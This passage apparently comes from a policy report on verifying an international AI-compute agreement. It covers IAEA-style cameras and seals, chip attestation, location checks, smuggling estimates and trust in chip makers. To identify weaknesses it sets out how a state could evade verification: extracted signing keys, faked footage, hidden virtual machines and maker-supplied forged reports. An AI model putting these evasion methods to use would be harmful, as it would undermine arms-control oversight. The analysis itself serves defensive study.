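A camera in A's building has the same basic weakness as a chip there, because A has physical access to it. But a camera is much simpler than an AI chip, and B can build it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses cameras made for this situation. According to the IAEA, each camera has a housing that reveals tampering, can run on batteries for long periods, and protects its data with three layers of cryptography. The agency also says that a secure core contains the image sensor and the secret keys, and that an active mechanism detects attempts to interfere with it.

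B could check footage from such a camera much as it checks a chip's attestation. The camera would number each image and sign it with a key held in the core. If A deleted an image, B would notice the missing number. A could not sign a substitute without the key, and opening the core to get it should trigger tamper detection. If A cut the power, the camera would run on its battery. If A cut the data line, signed images would stop arriving and B's software would raise an alarm.

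Seals protect places that a camera cannot view clearly. *IAEA Safeguards* describes one called COBRA, a loop of optical fibre with many cores. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores at random, so light shone through the loop makes a pattern unique to that seal. An inspector photographs the pattern at installation and compares it with a new photograph at each visit. The IAEA also has electronic seals that it can read remotely and link to its cameras. In a data centre, B could use a broken seal to find the right few minutes of footage.

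Another IAEA device, the laser curtain, detects anything that enters a protected area, so inspectors don't have to seal every container of spent fuel. B might place one across a row of racks instead of sealing each of A's 1,250 eight-GPU servers.

### What nuclear safeguards show

In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and verified 26,000 seals, according to its summary for that year. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives an availability above 99.9 per cent for its digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems in the year to June 2025, which means fewer than one failure per thousand uses. In Ukraine, the equipment helped the agency keep track of nuclear material at sites that its inspectors had trouble reaching.

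This is good evidence that cameras and seals can keep running for years in difficult conditions, but not that they are impossible to deceive. The figure measures breakdowns, so a deceived camera would count as working.

The publicly known failures have mostly been political. In the summer of 2021, a sabotage attack destroyed the agency's cameras at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj, Iran. Al-Monitor's *Iran will permit IAEA to replace damaged cameras at nuclear site* (2021) calls the cameras one of the main points of contention between Iran and the agency. Iran agreed to new cameras only in December, after carrying out "judicial and security checks" on the damaged ones, according to an Iranian outlet quoted by The Jerusalem Post. A gap of several months would cover most or all of the 116 days A needs with its 100 diverted chips. B's alarm would have gone off as designed, but B would not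 know who had destroyed the cameras or what A did while they were gone.

A host can also end monitoring altogether. *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (Hiroshima for Peace, 2024) quotes the IAEA as saying that it could not apply any safeguards in North Korea from the end of 2002 until July 2007, or since April 2009. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). It had warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not conclude that declared material was still in peaceful use. According to a later text for the agency's board, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year.

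Still, these interruptions were visible, which is much of what monitoring has to achieve under the covert model. A state that wants to cheat must either do so in front of the cameras or be seen shutting them off.

The nuclear precedent is also weaker because watching a chip reveals less than watching nuclear fuel. Nuclear Engineering International explains that the agency's basic method is to measure nuclear material and compare the amounts with the state's accounts, with cameras and seals as a complement. Fuel that has stayed in its sealed container has not gone into a bomb, but a chip can train a forbidden model for four months without being touched. Cameras in a data centre would therefore protect the devices that produce B's evidence, such as the chips' attestation or the network taps, but would reveal very little about the computation.

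Scale would also be a problem. If B put one seal on each of A's servers, this one site would need about a twentieth as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Four million H100s in eight-GPU servers would need 500,000 seals, about 19 times the IAEA's 2023 total. Money is less of an obstacle. The agency's roughly 55,600 pieces of equipment cost a little over €259 million, well under 1 per cent of the estimated cost of replacing those 4 million H100s.

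### Joining cameras to the chips' own reports

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes making a whole data centre verifiable from outside. CPUs, GPUs and network chips can already attest, but only separately. The proposal would extend attestation to the entire site and combine it with tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access, along with access controls whose records they can check. The operator could then prove claims about what was running inside, such as a model's general architecture, without revealing its weights.

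Combining the records would make each one harder to falsify. Suppose the door log shows a technician entering at 14:05, and a camera records her opening a server in rack 12 at 14:10 to remove a memory module. This normally requires turning the power off, so the server should restart afterwards and its GPUs should produce new attestation keys. B would expect to find these events in that order. A restart with no visit might mean that somebody avoided the cameras, although it could also be an ordinary software crash. If the footage showed an open server whose chips never restarted, B would have good reason to suspect either the footage or the attestation.

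Aarne thinks companies have commercial reasons to want such a system, because it would increase customers' trust and let AI companies show regulators in real time that they were meeting security requirements. But his proposal is a short outline. He says the protocols and physical security technology still need research and development, and that states cannot base an agreement on them until there are precise standards.

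Ordinary attestation does not show where a chip is, so it cannot confirm that the machine signing a report is in the room that the cameras watch. A could break into a server in a laboratory and pass off its reports as coming from the guarded hall. To prevent this, Sakurai (2026), of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes in *TEE Anchor* that an organisation vouch for the machines that it keeps in a secure place.

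Each server CPU that supports confidential computing has a unique identifier, which appears in the maker's certificates or the attestation report. When the organisation installs a machine, it reads this identifier and signs a certificate for it. A verifier later performs the usual attestation and checks whether the identifier in the report matches one in the organisation's certificates. A report relayed from a different machine fails this check. So does a report forged with a key stolen from another machine, because the maker's certificate ties that key to its own CPU's identifier.

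The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The prototype covers CPUs from Intel and AMD and a design from Arm, but not GPUs. Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware was available. Sakurai expects the method to work with any protected processor that can securely supply a unique identifier. Each H100 has its own signing key, so B could probably keep a similar list for GPUs.

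TEE Anchor relies on the organisation being honest, and Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. Here the organisation is State A, which could sign a certificate for any server, including one in its laboratory. B's inspectors would have to sign instead, or the two states could sign together after watching the installation. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, an existing project that Sakurai describes, is closer to this. Its members share a registry of chips and their locations, can witness machines in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and approve additions by majority vote. Sakurai considers the process costly compared with TEE Anchor, but rival states would need something like it.

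A certificate also doesn't show where a server went after the signing. If A carried a certified server out of the hall, its reports would still pass until someone revoked the certificate. B could link the two systems so that a broken seal or a gap in the footage automatically suspended the certificates of the servers involved. A would then have to let inspectors examine those servers before B accepted their reports again.

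### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

Cameras and seals will miss some things, so inspectors would also need to examine hardware. B's chance of finding at least one altered chip follows the formula for sampling records, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is now the share of chips that A has altered and n is the number that B examines at random. If A has altered 100 of 10,000 chips, B again needs to examine about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If inspectors examined three chips a day, B would have a better than even chance of finding an altered chip by day 23, when the secret training run would be only a fifth complete.

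Attacking fewer targets does not help A much if they make up the same share of the total. Suppose A attacks the CPUs of 13 servers, which control about 100 GPUs. These are about 1 per cent of the 1,250 servers, and B would have to examine roughly 260 servers for the same 95 per cent chance. This is slightly fewer than the formula gives, because inspectors would not examine the same server twice. But 260 is a fifth of the site's servers, so the inspections would disrupt A's work much more.

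As with records, the formula assumes that B recognises every alteration it examines. If an examination succeeds only with probability r, then rf replaces f, and if r is one in ten, B needs about 3,000 examinations instead of 300. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that examinations fail at random. A would study B's methods and choose an alteration that they cannot detect, so r would be zero and B would find nothing even if it examined all 10,000 chips.

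The size of r depends on what A has done. An inspector who opens a server can look for an extra circuit board under the memory. Changes within the silicon are far harder to find. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a chip against its published design as an open research problem. If each such examination destroyed the chip, 300 of them would also cost $9 million in H100s.

Inspectors can also miss an alteration because it was removed before they arrived. On some Intel systems, the 2025 attacks let an attacker extract the key that signs attestation reports. A could fit the device, take the key, remove the device and close the server in one visit. From then on A could forge reports, and an inspector would find a normal machine. B would have to catch A during that visit, so continuous footage and seals are more valuable here than extra inspections.

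### Which attacks physical monitoring would stop

Physical monitoring is most useful when A has to open servers after installation. To attack the CPUs in 13 servers, A would have to send someone to each one in view of the cameras and break or bypass 13 seals.

Repairs would give A some cover for attacks. If A's chips failed as often as those in Meta's Llama 3 training run, A would have more than 600 interruptions in 116 days. If a fifth of those required a technician to open a server, A could hide 13 attacks among over 100 legitimate openings. Replacing a faulty memory module also looks a lot like fitting a device beneath one. B might insist that its own staff watch each repair, or that A move the server to a bench with several cameras above it. Alternatively, A could leave broken servers sealed until the next inspection, but it would lose some computing capacity.

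Removing chips from the building should be easier to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives detecting removal as the main purpose of the cameras. B could also compare the inspectors' chip count with the list of chips still sending reports. Counting and filming work for any maker's chips, including those that cannot attest.

Cameras, seals and inspections do little against software attacks. State A's administrators have a legitimate reason to be logged in to the servers. If they know of a flaw in the CPU's firmware or in the protected virtual machine, they can exploit it from their desks. The cameras will show nothing unusual, the seals will stay intact, and an inspector who opens the server will find no extra hardware. Only better software, prompt updates or a separate source of evidence, such as network taps, would help State B.

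A camera also cannot reveal a function that the chip's maker has hidden in the silicon, because the function is there from the start and nobody has to open anything to use it. Cankaya would not trust any processor that the relying side had not made itself, even after an inspection.

Monitoring that starts at installation cannot prevent earlier tampering. If A intercepted a shipment and extracted keys from 13 CPUs before B's inspectors first saw them, the seals would protect machines that A had already compromised. Sakurai suggests organisations reset any stored information that an attacker could later use to forge reports, and Intel provides a factory reset for one of its technologies. B could require such a reset at every installation. It could also choose at random which of the delivered servers went into the monitored hall and which went to a laboratory. Cankaya thinks a complete design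 would have to secure every stage in the equipment's life, including the supply chain and the construction of the building.

Physical monitoring can make chips with known physical weaknesses good enough for some purposes if B controls the hardware from delivery onwards, but it cannot make up for an exploitable flaw in a chip's software.

### False footage and real secrets

A signature can prove which camera recorded an image, but not that the scene in front of the lens was real. A could place a screen in front of the camera that displayed an empty corridor. Modern AI makes convincing fake video easy to produce. The IAEA, which uses AI to review its footage, has warned that advances in AI could undermine safeguards.

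B has some fairly simple defences. It could install lamps that flash in a pattern it picks at random, so a video made in advance would show the wrong pattern. It could point cameras at each other, which would make it hard to put a screen in front of one without another recording it. Seals and laser curtains would give B evidence that does not depend on images. These measures would need testing against people who have good video generators and a copy of the room.

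A also has reason to worry about the cameras, which might record passwords on screens, the layout of the network or the faces of engineers whom B's intelligence services would like to recruit. A could insist on inspecting the cameras before installation and on positions that show only the doors and the outsides of the racks. Cankaya would allow some of the sensors that B installs, such as those that detect suspicious radio signals, to send nothing off the site except an alarm.

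The states could handle footage the way Cankaya's design handles network traffic. The cameras would store encrypted images in A's building and send B only hashes. B would later choose some periods at random, add those around any alarm, and view the footage in a room that both states controlled. Software could do much of the reviewing. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning analysis of its footage at seven facilities in Canada, and says this substantially reduces inspectors' review time. However, recognising that a fuel container has moved is probably easier than telling whether a memory replacement is legitimate.

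Inspectors and guards can leak secrets too, or take bribes. Cankaya suggests that A require teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other. This would make it harder for either state to corrupt a whole team, but it would also bring more foreigners into a building that A wants to keep private.

### Is this still remote verification?

Nuclear experience suggests that cameras and seals do not remove the need for visits. In 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission, but its staff still carried out 3,136 verifications in the field. They spent 14,302 days there, an average of about 39 people each day of the year. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

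A scheme like Aarne's could remain mostly remote. B would receive the chips' reports, the door records and the alarms every day, and inspectors would visit to install equipment, examine randomly chosen servers and investigate alarms. If a team could examine ten chips a day, 300 examinations would take 30 working days.

Cankaya's version may go further, since it allows vetted guards as well as cameras and sensors. If B needed guards in the hall around the clock to believe the chips' reports, A would have accepted most of the intrusion that remote verification was meant to avoid. B might then do better to have the guards protect its own equipment, such as network taps, which would not depend on the security of A's chips. If A refused to admit any inspectors, B could not install or check the cameras and would have to rely on what the chips could prove by themselves.

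## Whether current chips can reveal undeclared use

State A could be breaking the agreement even if the cameras and seals work, nobody has tampered with anything, and every report that State B receives from A's chips is true. A true report on one piece of work doesn't show what else the chips did. B also needs what Gloria Z calls completeness, an upper limit on the computing that A's declarations leave out. The undeclared work could run on chips that B already checks or on chips that B doesn't know exist.

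### What attestation leaves out

An attestation covers one protected virtual machine as it starts, so A could run a second one beside it, with a different model and no logging. The approved machine cannot detect the second one because the technology is designed to isolate virtual machines from each other. Gloria Z calls this difference between checking one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan". A's reports could make every GPU look fully occupied with permitted work while A used some of the computing power for undeclared work.

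A can also switch the protected mode off, and B then gets no protected record of the work.

Even an unreported 1 per cent of the site's capacity, running at 10^17 operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10^24 operations in about 116 days. The longer the site runs, the smaller the share B can miss without hidden work reaching the threshold. In a year the site could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, so B would have to account for all but 0.3 per cent of them. If the hidden work ran at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, that 1 per cent of capacity would take about 290 days to reach the threshold, and B could miss about 0.8 per cent of capacity over a year.

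The agreement could require all 10,000 chips to be assigned to approved virtual machines at all times. A GPU assigned to one approved machine should not be available to another. B could then send every chip a fresh nonce each hour and expect 240,000 valid reports a day. Gloria Z thinks such a rule might provide completeness within one facility, if the chips' security holds.

A might still restart some chips between two challenges, use them for something else and restart them again before the next report. Each full reset produces a new attestation key, so B would know that a chip had restarted, but not what it did in the meantime. Because faults also cause restarts, B would have to look for chips that restarted far more often than the rest. The rule also cannot cover chips without a usable protected mode, such as the A100 or the Blackwell racks built around Nvidia's Grace processor.

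### Counting what the chips did

A chip's performance counters record how many operations of various kinds it has carried out. If they showed twice as much work as A had declared, B would know that the declaration was incomplete. But Nvidia turns the counters off in confidential mode because they can reveal secrets. Gloria Z cites an attack called CounterSEVeillance, which worked because some operations run differently depending on the values they process. B therefore can't have a chip both prove which software it runs and count its operations. Nvidia could perhaps make both possible by letting only approved software read the counters and release a rough total, but that would be a new feature.

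Current chips also supply coarser readings. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's software for managing large numbers of GPUs collects their utilisation, memory use, traffic with other chips and power draw (including brief spikes). These readings could help B, since training and inference produce different patterns of power use and network traffic.

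The owner installs and manages the program that collects the usage figures, so State A could change them before they left the building. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software includes attestation, which TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes as confirming that the components are genuine and their configuration intact. That would help State B identify the machine it was dealing with, but it would not make every usage figure trustworthy.

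A memory challenge tests what is in a chip's memory. Cankaya's version fills a pod's memory with random data. In the version Gloria Z describes, the declared model stays in place, and B sends the GPU a calculation that depends on the model's weights, with a short deadline. If A has moved the weights out to make room for another model, the GPU has to fetch them back and the answer arrives late.

This limits what A can store, but does not measure what the chip computes. Suppose the declared model uses 60 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes. A could use the other 20 for a different job and still pass every challenge, and 10,000 such GPUs would have 200 terabytes free. Current GPUs can perform the calculation, but B would need equipment it trusts near the chip to time the answer. Gloria Z notes that researchers have tried related protocols on a small model inside a CPU's protected environment, but still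 need to test them on leading models in real data centres.

B could also compare the declared work with everything the site could have done:

undeclared computation ≤ site's capacity − declared work that B has confirmed.

At full speed, A's chips could perform 10^26 operations in 116 days. If they actually ran at 40 per cent of full speed, B could not rule out another 6 × 10^25 operations, 60 times the threshold. As with the power meters, the result depends on how well B knows the best achievable utilisation. To rule out more than 10^24 undeclared operations, B would have to know that A's chips could not have run at more than 41 per cent of full speed.

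Idle chips make the accounting harder because A can have legitimate reasons for leaving chips idle. People ask models fewer questions at night, and a site needs some capacity in reserve. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs in October 2026 whose owners had left a monitoring tool open to the internet. Nearly 60 per cent of those GPUs showed zero utilisation at the time. Lava does not claim that its sample represents the industry, but B would be unwise to treat every idle chip as a sign of cheating.

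*How to Catch a GPU* proposes a blunter remedy, which is to turn off any hardware that nobody can verify and keep checking that it stays off. It is much easier to tell from a power meter whether a chip is running than what kind of work it is doing. With chips off, A could not respond quickly to a surge in demand, so B might have to let A keep some idle chips on and accept a larger margin of error.

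### Finding a chip by the time it takes to reply

None of these methods helps with a chip that A has moved to another building. Most work on locating chips is for a similar problem with US export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and wants to know whether chips sold to other countries end up there.

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark records the time. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

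distance in kilometres ≤ 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. (A radio link can carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to about 1,500 kilometres but leaves the conclusion the same.)

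A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways to exploit the method. A smuggler could add delay to hide where a chip is, or use fast private fibre to make it seem to be somewhere else. Someone who took over a landmark could falsify the measurements. The paper suggests placing many landmarks near countries where smuggling is likely and registering each chip at a specific location.

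An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimates that the method's firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and its landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is about the price of 400 H100s. Developers have already built a basic version for the H100. However, a chip cannot reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so the method would miss a theft during shipping until somebody noticed that the chip had never come online.

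*Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also favours reply-time checks, with inspections to follow up suspicious results. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's researchers, explained how they reached this conclusion. They assessed whether five kinds of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only reply-time checks and physical inspections passed. GPS belonged to the same broad category as reply-time checks but was not secure enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more smuggled chips per dollar than reply-time checks in any of them.

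That result ranks the two methods, but the cheaper one could still miss many chips. CSET is more cautious than Avellar and Grunewald, who rate the method's effectiveness as high. It expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It also describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The two studies disagree less than these differences suggest, since both assess whether the checks would make smuggling harder, which is a much weaker test than State B needs.

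One difference is that B needs a more precise location than an export regulator does. The regulator mainly wants to know which country a chip is in, while B wants to know whether it is in A's declared hall or in a laboratory across town. A signal covers one kilometre and back in a hundredth of a millisecond, and the time a chip takes to sign its reply could easily vary by more than that. B would therefore need a landmark inside or beside the hall, and would have to protect it from A as carefully as it protected the cameras.

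The other difference is that State A can keep a chip offline so that it sends no reply. State B learns something from the missing reply only if it has a register that lists the chip. The list of registered chips that failed to respond is then more useful evidence than the locations of the others.

### Asking to see the chip

B could also use the register to ask A to produce particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that US officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. Under a treaty, A might bring them to a neutral office instead. As with inspections, B would need about 300 random requests for a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one of 100 missing chips. The method works with any maker's chips, including those that cannot attest.

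It would disrupt A's work, but data centres already replace chips that fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate A would replace about 45 of its chips annually, so 300 requests would be a noticeable addition unless B spread them over several years or provided temporary replacements.

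A serial number on a label is weak evidence that a working chip is present. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly replaced missing servers with non-working replicas that carried genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. One defendant also allegedly posed as a local law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs, and suggest using a powered-on chip's attestation to confirm its identity.

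Attestation and reply-time checks both fail if A has extracted a chip's signing key, because another machine can then answer in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by the small physical differences that exist between any two chips of the same model, which are harder to copy than a key. Their proof of concept recognised previously fingerprinted GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

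Their abstract describes the tests as small-scale but does not give the number of GPUs. The number matters because a method that identified 100 chips without a mistake could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3 per cent. That would mean 300 misidentified chips at A's site, three times as many as A needs to divert. A larger test would also have to include chips that had aged or run at different temperatures, and attempts to imitate another chip's fingerprint. Until then, the result justifies more research, but B could not rely on it.

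### Nvidia's software and American law

Nvidia has built its own location software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the software uses the chips' confidential computing features and measures communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. The company planned to start with Blackwell and was looking at ways to support Hopper and the older Ampere generation, which includes the A100.

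The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, was initially optional. Jacobs pointed out that this made it unlikely to stop smuggling, since an operator could decline to install it. Nvidia first used commercial pressure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join to become official partners, though Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

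On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further, announcing that it would require Fleet Intelligence at all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has also not given a timetable or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

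The research organisation Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, so Fleet Intelligence covers about half a per cent of them. Its coverage will grow, but it seems unlikely to reach the owners B would worry about most, because smugglers have no partnership with Nvidia to lose by not joining.

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's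 Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last senator whose approval the Chip Security Act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but Congress had not yet voted on the final version at that point, so the Act was not yet law.

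The March text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Options include reply-time checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, argues that the audits should be random, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand. A clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

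A law like this could help a future treaty by funding landmarks and giving engineers experience of tracking chips on a large scale. But it would not provide the evidence a treaty needs, because it covers only chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there. If State A were the United States, the law would produce no evidence about chips in the country's own data centres.

Location checks also can't reveal who is using a chip. A company can rent chips abroad over the internet while each chip stays where it should be. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere that rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Under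 a treaty, A's companies could rent chips in a country that had not joined, so the agreement would have to cover cloud services as well as hardware.

### Chips that nobody has tracked

B cannot look for missing chips if they were never on the register. Some of these would be smuggled chips, and estimates of their number vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to a blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 alone. Feldgoise told her that such figures are uncertain because they are inferred from the schemes that investigators have uncovered, and nobody knows whether 50 or 90 per cent of the trade remains hidden.

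Nvidia disagrees that smuggling is a large problem. After Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips on internet addresses that appeared to be in China, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the smuggling shown in recent court cases amounted to "less than one half of one percent". But court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have discovered. Lava's evidence is also limited, because a network connection can pass through China while the chip is somewhere else.

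In the running case, even the lowest estimate of 290,000 chips is far too many, since A needs 100, or about one in every 2,900. If all 290,000 could work together at full speed, they would pass 10^24 operations in about an hour, but chips scattered among many owners could not work together this way.

Large hidden sites are easier to find than small ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 100 H100s would use about a hundredth of that and could fit inside an ordinary building, so satellites are better suited to a much higher threshold. To reach 10^26 operations in 116 days, A would need 10,000 chips, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect at one site. But A could divide the chips among several buildings, or use 1,000 of them for a little over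 three years.

Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of whom it could not identify. But it has identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so a government with intelligence agencies and legal powers should do better. *How to Catch a GPU* still concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls.

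A trained model can sometimes provide evidence of which chips it was trained on. Training normally begins by filling the model with random numbers, and the usual software divides this job among a GPU's main computing units. A Hopper chip has 132 of these units and a Blackwell chip has 148 or 152, so the two leave slightly different patterns in the numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that the group UnemploymentLabs recreated the process and found patterns matching Blackwell in several published Chinese models. The match disappeared when the researchers changed the number of units.

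B could use this method to check whether a model A had released was trained on the type of chip A declared. The method would not reveal where the chips were or who owned them, and A might evade it by using different software. B would also need the model's weights, which A would have no reason to publish if the training run was secret.

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that countries could agree to track every new chip from these factories to a monitored data centre and, in the worst case, to halt production. B would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

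That search would still have to cover every chip sold before tracking started. Location software can do little to find these chips, because an owner hiding one will not install the update. They would also wear out slowly. If they failed at 0.45 per cent a year, the replacement rate at the supercomputing centre, about 96 per cent would still work after ten years, though older chips may fail more often. They would be slower than new chips by then, but the threshold is a number of operations, so 100 hidden H100s would still reach it in 116 days.

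## Whether rival states can trust each other's chip makers

Even if State A could never break into its AI chips, State B would still have to trust the company that made them and any government that could pressure that company. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification through the chip itself.

### What a maker could do with its signing keys

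B accepts a chip's report because a chain of certificates links its signature to the maker. But the signature proves only that somebody used the right key. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports about any software without having the chip.

For example, the maker could give A secret copies of the keys in the 100 diverted chips. An ordinary server could then receive B's nonce, add the measurements of the approved software and sign the result. B would see a fresh report with a valid signature while the real chips did something else. With similar help from the CPU's maker, A could also forge workload certificates and show B a full log of jobs that never ran. Nvidia says it destroys its copies of the private keys, but B cannot confirm that it has deleted every copy.

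The maker could also generate a new key and certify that it belongs to a genuine H100. B could detect this by checking the certificate against a list recorded at installation, but a copied key would still pass because its certificate would be on the list.

A dishonest maker might be able to deceive B without forging anything, because B judges a report by comparing its measurements with values the maker supplies. The maker could write and sign firmware that leaves certain jobs out of the log, then list that firmware's hash as approved. The chip would then correctly report that it was running approved firmware. A function hidden in the silicon would be even harder to notice, since the measurements cover only software.

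No chip maker is publicly known to have forged attestation reports for a government, but B has to consider what a government could make a company do. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed 11 days earlier, saying it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". Such influence wouldn't necessarily give the government access to Nvidia's keys, but a Chinese verifier would find it hard to believe that Nvidia could refuse a serious request from Washington.

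### Why the fear runs both ways

The chip's owner also has reason to distrust the maker, because a maker that can sign firmware could sign a version that sends out data, slows the chip or introduces errors. The owner decides when to install updates but cannot read closed firmware to see what it does. Which state has more to fear depends on where the chips come from.

| Chips | What the verifier fears from the maker | What the owner fears from the maker |
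|---|---|---|
| American chips in the United States | China fears false reports | Little |
| American chips in China | Little | China fears spying or sabotage |
| Chinese chips in China | The United States fears false reports | Little |
| Chinese chips in the United States | Little | The United States fears spying or sabotage |

Changing suppliers therefore only moves the risk from one state to the other. Gloria Z thinks relying only on makers based in one country is probably unacceptable.

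### China's questions to Nvidia

The dispute in the second row of the table has already happened. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 to China.

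The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. It also mentioned calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

Nvidia told reporters that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a secret way into a chip is a vulnerability whoever it was meant for, because hackers could find it too. As an example, it cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while letting the government obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip that could let others tamper with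 the system. Nvidia also distinguishes a kill switch built into hardware from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

Neither side's public case settles whether the H20 has a backdoor. Claims from unnamed experts are weak evidence that it does, and even if Nvidia had the technology, the H20 might not contain it. Nvidia's denial is also weak evidence, because outsiders cannot check it against the chip's full design. In its post, Nvidia calls for independent validation of security, which in this case would have to include experts China trusts.

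A commentary published by China Diplomacy (2025) argued that the allegations had precedents. It mentioned reports that American authorities had hidden trackers in shipments of sensitive technology, and described the chip-tracking bill in Congress as a demand for "backdoors". That description goes too far, because a clause in the bill rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch. But Nvidia has since announced that it will require its location software at many data centres abroad.

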